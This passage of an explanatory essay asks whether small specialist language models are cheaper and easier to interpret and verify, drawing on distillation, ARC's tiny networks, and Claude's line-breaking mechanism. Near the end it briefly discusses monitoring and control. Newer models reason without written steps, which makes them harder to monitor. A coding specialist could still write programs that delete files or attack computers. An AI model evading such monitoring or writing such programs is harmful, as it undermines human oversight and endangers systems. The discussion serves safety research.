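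OpenAI explained the closure in an email quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, saying that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning. OpenAI sells those newer models, and Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells tools for improving agents without retraining them. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) cautions that the big laboratories increasingly train their models for a handful of uses and for their own harnesses. A general model may therefore need more adjustment for other work.

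Some companies are training more models. According to Laurie Voss of the AI monitoring company Arize, whom Sawers quotes, the industry is split. Companies such as Cursor and Cognition, which make coding tools, have specialist teams and their own GPU clusters and keep training models on data from their products. Most others now improve the prompts and tools around a general model. This roughly fits the break-even calculation, since a company with millions of coding requests can spread *F* and *M* over far more tokens than one with a few thousand.

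An organisation can also have reasons other than price to own a specialised model. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside provider, and a factory may need a model that works without an internet connection. A model run from downloaded weights also has no shutdown date, so its owner can decide when to replace it.

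## What a small specialist shows about interpretability

A small specialist can be informative as an experiment even if it never pays for itself. Suppose an engineer makes a coding model a tenth the size of a general one, and it writes code equally well. It is tempting to conclude that the general model uses about a tenth of its network for code, and that researchers could come to understand that tenth. But this conclusion combines three separate claims:

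- *Fit*: some small network can match the general model's outputs on the task.
- *Separability*: the general model does the task with a small part of its own network, and that part would work without the rest.
- *Legibility*: people can understand how that part works.

The small coding model proves only that coding can fit in a small network. If coding were separable in the large model, an engineer could copy out the part that does it and use that part as the specialist, so separability would imply fit. But a task can fit in a small network without being separable in the large one, and a separable part can still be too complicated to understand.

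### Same outputs, different computation

*Distilled Circuits* (2025) describes earlier findings that a distilled student can reproduce its teacher's predictions with different internal mechanisms, and that students often rely on misleading correlations. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a training objective that rewards the student for matching the teacher's circuits as well as its outputs. Students trained this way had mechanisms more like the teacher's and did better than students trained on outputs alone, which suggests that copying the outputs isn't enough to copy the mechanism.

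Even without a teacher, networks can learn different ways to do the same task. In *Counting in Small Transformers* (2025), small networks learned to count how often each item occurred in a sequence. Some compared the items with one another, while others kept an inventory of the possible items. Layer width affects how well each strategy works, so shrinking a network could change how it solves a task.

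Pruning is better evidence of separability because the specialist keeps some of the original weights. But recovery training restored Llama's loss on Python even after half its neurons were removed at random, so a pruned model may work mostly because of that training. A cleaner test is to run the part supposed to carry the capability alone, without retraining, as Vigouroux and Sharkey did with their CSS submodel.

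### Small networks that nobody understands

*AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes networks whose parameters would all fit on a few sheets of paper. One family reads a list of numbers, one at a time, and must give the position of the second largest. ARC counts a network as explained only if someone can estimate its accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running it on examples.

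The network for lists of two numbers has 10 parameters, and ARC worked out that it makes about one mistake in 13,000. ARC also more or less understands a network with 32 parameters. It has not managed to explain the next network it studied closely, which has 16 neurons and 432 parameters and handles lists of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy.

The researchers worked out that five of the neurons track maximums, some of which leave out a recent number. These are useful because, when the number left out is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second largest. Most of the other 11 neurons have too many strong connections to analyse in this way. The researchers then used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. People can understand this network, but it is larger than the original, with 22 neurons and, in this design, 726 parameters.

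ARC's standard is strict, and an explanation of the five neurons might be enough for someone who only wanted a rough idea of how the network works. But if a network with 432 parameters can be hard to explain fully, a specialist with a billion won't be easy to understand just because it is smaller than a general model.

It can also be possible to understand a mechanism without being able to split it into parts. For example, Newgas's pair-checking network follows a short rule but has no separate part for any one pair.

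### How a language model breaks lines

Emails and old source code often have a fixed line width. To predict such text, a model has to start a new line whenever the next word won't fit. This is hard for a language model because it receives tokens, which don't come with character counts.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps lines within a fixed width. In one prompt, the lines were at most 50 characters wide, and the last was "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. Adding a space and "aluminum" would have brought it to 51, and Claude correctly started a new line. When the atomic number was 50, Claude wrote "tin" on the same line, where it fitted.

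Claude keeps a count of the characters since the last line break. To see how, the researchers averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Giving every count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. Putting all the counts on a straight line would require either very small gaps between neighbouring counts or very large values for high counts.

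The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. As a simplified example, put the counts on a circle, with count *i* at angle ω*i* and line width *k* at angle ω*k*. An attention head can rotate the count by a fixed angle ωε and then take the dot product of the two vectors, which gives

cos(ω(*k* − *i* − ε)).

Within one turn of the circle, this product is largest when exactly ε characters remain, for any line width. On a straight scale, the product would be *i* × *k*, which has no peak near the end of the line.

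Several of Claude's attention heads make this kind of comparison, each with a different offset. One of them alone can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but their combined output can. Several heads also share the counting. Five in the first layer estimate the count mainly from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

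Deleting the directions that hold the character count raised the loss considerably where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the count with a different one changed whether Claude broke the line. So Claude has a small, specific mechanism for counting characters, which is evidence that this part of the task is separable.

But besides counting, Claude has to predict the next word, which in the example requires knowing which element has atomic number 13. A submodel containing only the counting mechanism couldn't decide whether to break the line. A short program can wrap existing text, but predicting line breaks in unfinished text requires the knowledge needed to continue it.

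The mechanism is fairly clear, though Gurnee and colleagues list several gaps. They don't know how Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of more than one token. They also found that splitting the count into ten separate features gave a correct but needlessly complicated account, a problem they call a "complexity tax". Describing the curve was simpler, but only possible because they knew which quantity it represented.

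The curve may not explain all of the skill either. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a model fine-tuned directly on line-breaking with one fine-tuned to arrange its counts along an idealised helix. The directly trained model had the smaller line-breaking error (4.6 characters, against 7.3), but over counts from 20 to 300 it matched the helix hardly better than the original model did.

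### What a failed specialist would show

Much smaller models than Claude can predict line breaks. When Michaud, Liu and colleagues looked for quanta in Pythia-70m, one of their 400 clusters consisted of line breaks in fixed-width text. The technology company T-Tech, in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), later tested other open models on text wrapped at 150 characters:

| Model | Parameters | Line breaks predicted correctly |
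|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 160 million | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 410 million | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 39.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 62.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 77.9% |

Pythia-410m predicts line breaks well, although tests of the GPT-2 family alone might have led a researcher to conclude that this takes far more than 1.5 billion parameters. T-Tech suspects that the difference comes mainly from each model's training data and how much formatted text it contained.

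A failure to make a small coding specialist would raise similar doubts, because the method might be at fault rather than the model's size. Distillation and training from scratch, for example, failed to produce the tiny digit classifiers that pruning found. If a better method succeeded at the same size, that would show the first method was at fault.

Training might also fail to find weights that exist, as it did when networks had to learn 16-bit parity from composite samples alone. Researchers know that suitable weights exist for parity because they can write them down by hand. Nobody can do that for Python, so even many failed attempts wouldn't prove that no small coding network exists.

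If the task depends on a large algorithm that all tasks share, specialists in every subject should have a similar minimum size, and better methods would not lower it much. Such results would be strong evidence against separability.

They would not necessarily refute local simplicity. If the shared algorithm were compact, the computation on each input could still be simple, and researchers would have to understand it only once. Local simplicity would fail if the algorithm were large and used most of its parts on every input.

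A task can also need a large network because the task covers many facts. A model that answers any question about Wikidata has to store all of Wikidata's facts, although each question may need only one or two. No small specialist could match it without outside documents, but the computation behind each answer might still be simple.

### How the parts might change with scale

Michaud (2026) describes an idealised counterpart of a neural network, the "disentangled model", in which the mechanisms are separate. Local simplicity then means that only a few mechanisms are active on any one input. He considers two ways this model might change as the real network grows.

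The larger network may mainly add rarer and rarer parts. Each input would remain about as simple to explain as before, but explaining the whole network would take much more work. By a rough estimate from the quanta model, using the exponent of 0.083 measured for Pythia, the 1,000 most common parts would cover 46% of tokens, and the most common million would cover 70%. The millionth part would be needed about once in 40 million tokens, so a researcher would have to search roughly 800 million tokens to find 20 examples of it. These figures depend heavily on the exponent, which is uncertain.

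Alternatively, the larger network may add parts that it uses often. There would then be fewer obscure parts to find, but the computation on an ordinary input would be more complicated, so local simplicity would hold less well as networks grow.

If most of the parts that larger models add are rarely used, a specialist for ordinary Python could stay about the same size as general models grow, but if many are used often, the specialist would have to grow too or fall behind. Researchers could investigate this by decomposing models of several sizes and counting the parts active on the same text. Vigouroux and Sharkey's count of about 90 active parts on CSS is a starting point, but it comes from one very small model.

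### The case for simple internals

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks researchers gave up too early on studying neurons directly. A well-known neuron in one early vision model reacted to both cats' faces and car fronts, and hardly any neurons in the last layer of the early model InceptionV1 made sense. Many researchers took this as evidence of superposition, but Cammarata blames flaws in the model's architecture and weak tools for examining neurons. He reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, make 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

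He presents his view as a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, so Goodfire has a commercial interest in the idea. But Goodfire's evidence now includes language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a blog post by testingthewaters, summarises another Goodfire study, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in mixture-of-experts models raised the loss by only 2.9%.

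That result supports local simplicity for single inputs. It doesn't show that a task needs only 8% of the neurons, because the strongest activations can be in different neurons on each token. Even if every neuron were easy to interpret, the task might not have a simple explanation. If writing Python used 100,000 neurons, each with an obvious function, a researcher would still have to explain how they work together.

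In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI compares a well-known 2022 circuit with circuits his team found in weight-sparse transformers. The older circuit, for a simple language task, included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each and didn't explain the MLP layers. The newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This suggests that some of the apparent complexity of circuits comes from how networks are trained and which units researchers examine, although Gao concedes that comparing new sparse models with existing dense ones is awkward.

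Gao also acknowledges that every current method still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, and that neurons chosen at random from his sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. He regards full understanding as a bet that might not succeed.

### The case for messy internals

In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* (2024), Daniel Tan wrote that he gave up this kind of research after concluding that "Model internals are messy". He argued that if the methods worked well, researchers would already have mapped many interesting circuits in models with 7 billion parameters. But the 2022 circuit was still the most interesting one he knew of, and researchers couldn't agree on what a feature was. He had also found little when he searched for the circuit behind refusals in a small Gemma model. He wrote before the work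 on line-breaking and weight-sparse transformers, which has since provided some of the examples he found lacking.

A reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* raises the more basic problem that no person could hold a complete explanation of a capable model in mind, because such a model has to absorb much of the world's detail. Explaining only one behaviour doesn't fully avoid this, because the researcher must still rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changes the answer. The reply mentions self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers delete one, so the deleted part can seem unimportant even though the model normally relies on it.

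Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find an explanation for every small region of the data but no single explanation that covers them all. If so, local simplicity would be true, and a specialist might work well in each region, but the explanations together still wouldn't amount to an understanding of the general model.

Two large interpretability teams have also changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Lindsey gives several reasons for a similar shift at Anthropic. The team needs to investigate misbehaviour by current models, and newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from their outputs. These are reasons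 to hurry, but a team could accept them and still believe that the internals are simple, so the changes of direction are only weak evidence that the internals are messy.

Line-breaking is better evidence because researchers studied the mechanism itself. They found an orderly computation, but explaining most of this one modest skill took seven people and a dictionary of 10 million features. The team first looked for the mechanism without the dictionary and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities, so the simple description came late. This supports the view that many internals are orderly but take a lot of work to explain. It is weaker evidence about skills such as planning a long program, where researchers may not know what to look for.

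### Are narrow models easier to verify?

Michaud and colleagues hope that narrow systems will be easier to verify. They also point out that acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills, so a collection of narrow tools might be easier for people to control than one general system.

Some of the safety benefit comes from restricting what a system can output. The headline classifier has only 35 valid labels, and ordinary software can reject anything else, so the classifier can't give a user instructions for making a weapon, whatever its weights contain. The same restriction would work on the full-size teacher, so this benefit doesn't depend on the model being small.

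A narrow task is also easier to test, because there are fewer kinds of input to cover. With 10,000 random examples, a developer can measure an accuracy of about 95% to within roughly 0.4 percentage points. Rare failures are much harder to rule out. If a model passes all *n* random tests, the developer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that it fails less than once in a million inputs would therefore take about 3 million tests with no failures, and the result would apply only to inputs like those tested.

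In principle, reasoning from the weights could do better than testing. ARC calculated the error rate of its 10-parameter network with a handful of operations, whereas testing would have taken tens of thousands of examples. For the 432-parameter network, however, ARC says that matching the accuracy of random testing with the same amount of computation would be a major breakthrough. Specialised language models are millions of times larger, so developers will have to rely mainly on testing.

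Compression might make a specialist harder to interpret. If a smaller network packs more features into each neuron, each neuron will be harder to understand on its own. Weight-sparse transformers and ARC's hand-built network are easier to understand, but they need more computation or more parameters. A developer who cares most about verification might therefore prefer a larger, sparser specialist and give up some of the savings.

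How much narrowness helps also depends on what the model's outputs can do. A model specialised for coding may be unable to answer questions about history or cookery, but it can write a program that deletes files or attacks another computer. Its developer would still need to check the programs and limit what they can access when they run.
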